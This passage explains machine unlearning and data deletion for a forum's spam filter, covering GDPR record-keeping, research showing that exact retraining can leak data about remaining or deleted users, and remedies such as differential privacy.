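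Even that would be too much under the strictest standard, an ideal defined by Garg and colleagues. It requires the operator's memory to look as if the deleted posts had never existed, which rules out any record of their deletion. But Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles, which is difficult without some record of how it handled requests. A reasonable compromise is to keep totals by class and reason for the long term, and details about terms and accounts only until the operator has tested the new filter and dealt with any damage.

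Honouring a deletion can require keeping more data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. Different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, suppose a program stores only the largest number it has received. It stores 5 whether it received 5 and 3 or 5 and 1. If the owner of the 5 withdraws it, the program should store 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, but it has kept nothing to distinguish the two. Radić and colleagues conclude that models built for this kind of unlearning may have to retain more about their training data than ordinary models do.

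Retraining from scratch avoids that problem but can expose the data of people who didn't delete anything. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* gives an example with a median. A dataset contains ten 0s, one person's secret value between 0 and 1, and twelve 1s, so the median is 1. If an attacker who contributed one of the 1s deletes it, 22 numbers remain, and the median (taking the lower of the two middle numbers) is now the secret value.

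The paper also proves the much stronger result that exact retraining can let an attacker reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The proof uses a task that an operator can carry out with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. The attacker needs to control only a few records, and that number can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The number of these records still in the dataset determines which questions about it the system answers, so each deletion releases new answers, which together reveal nearly everything. The task was designed for the proof and doesn't resemble a spam filter. The result shows that exact retraining doesn't guarantee privacy in general, but it doesn't show how much any real filter leaks.

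To rule out such leaks, the paper proposes a different standard, under which someone who knows the first output and the deleted records should learn nothing more from the later outputs. An exact sum meets this standard because the new sum is the old one minus the deleted number. The word counts in Naive Bayes are sums, so deletions from them reveal nothing new about the remaining posts, as long as no posts are added at the same time. The standard deliberately does not protect the deleted posts, and the difference between the two sets of counts reveals their words.

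Chourasia and Shah show that exact retraining can also fail to protect people who withdraw their data, even from an observer who never sees the old model. In their example, the model is the sum of three numbers, which are either −2, −1 and 2 or −2, 1 and 2. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number withdraws, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The first set sums to −1, so only 2 remains, while the second sums to 1, so only −2 remains. Someone who knows how people react and sees only the final number can tell whether the deleted middle value was −1 or 1.

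Their remedy is to protect the remaining records with differential privacy and to keep no hidden information that deleted records have influenced. A log of deletions is such information if the operator uses it to decide how to train the next filter. The five examples that the forum added have the same problem, because it wrote them in response to the 18 deletions, so later filters carry a trace of what members removed. The forum could avoid this by writing a few examples for every insult its moderators know about, before anyone deletes anything.
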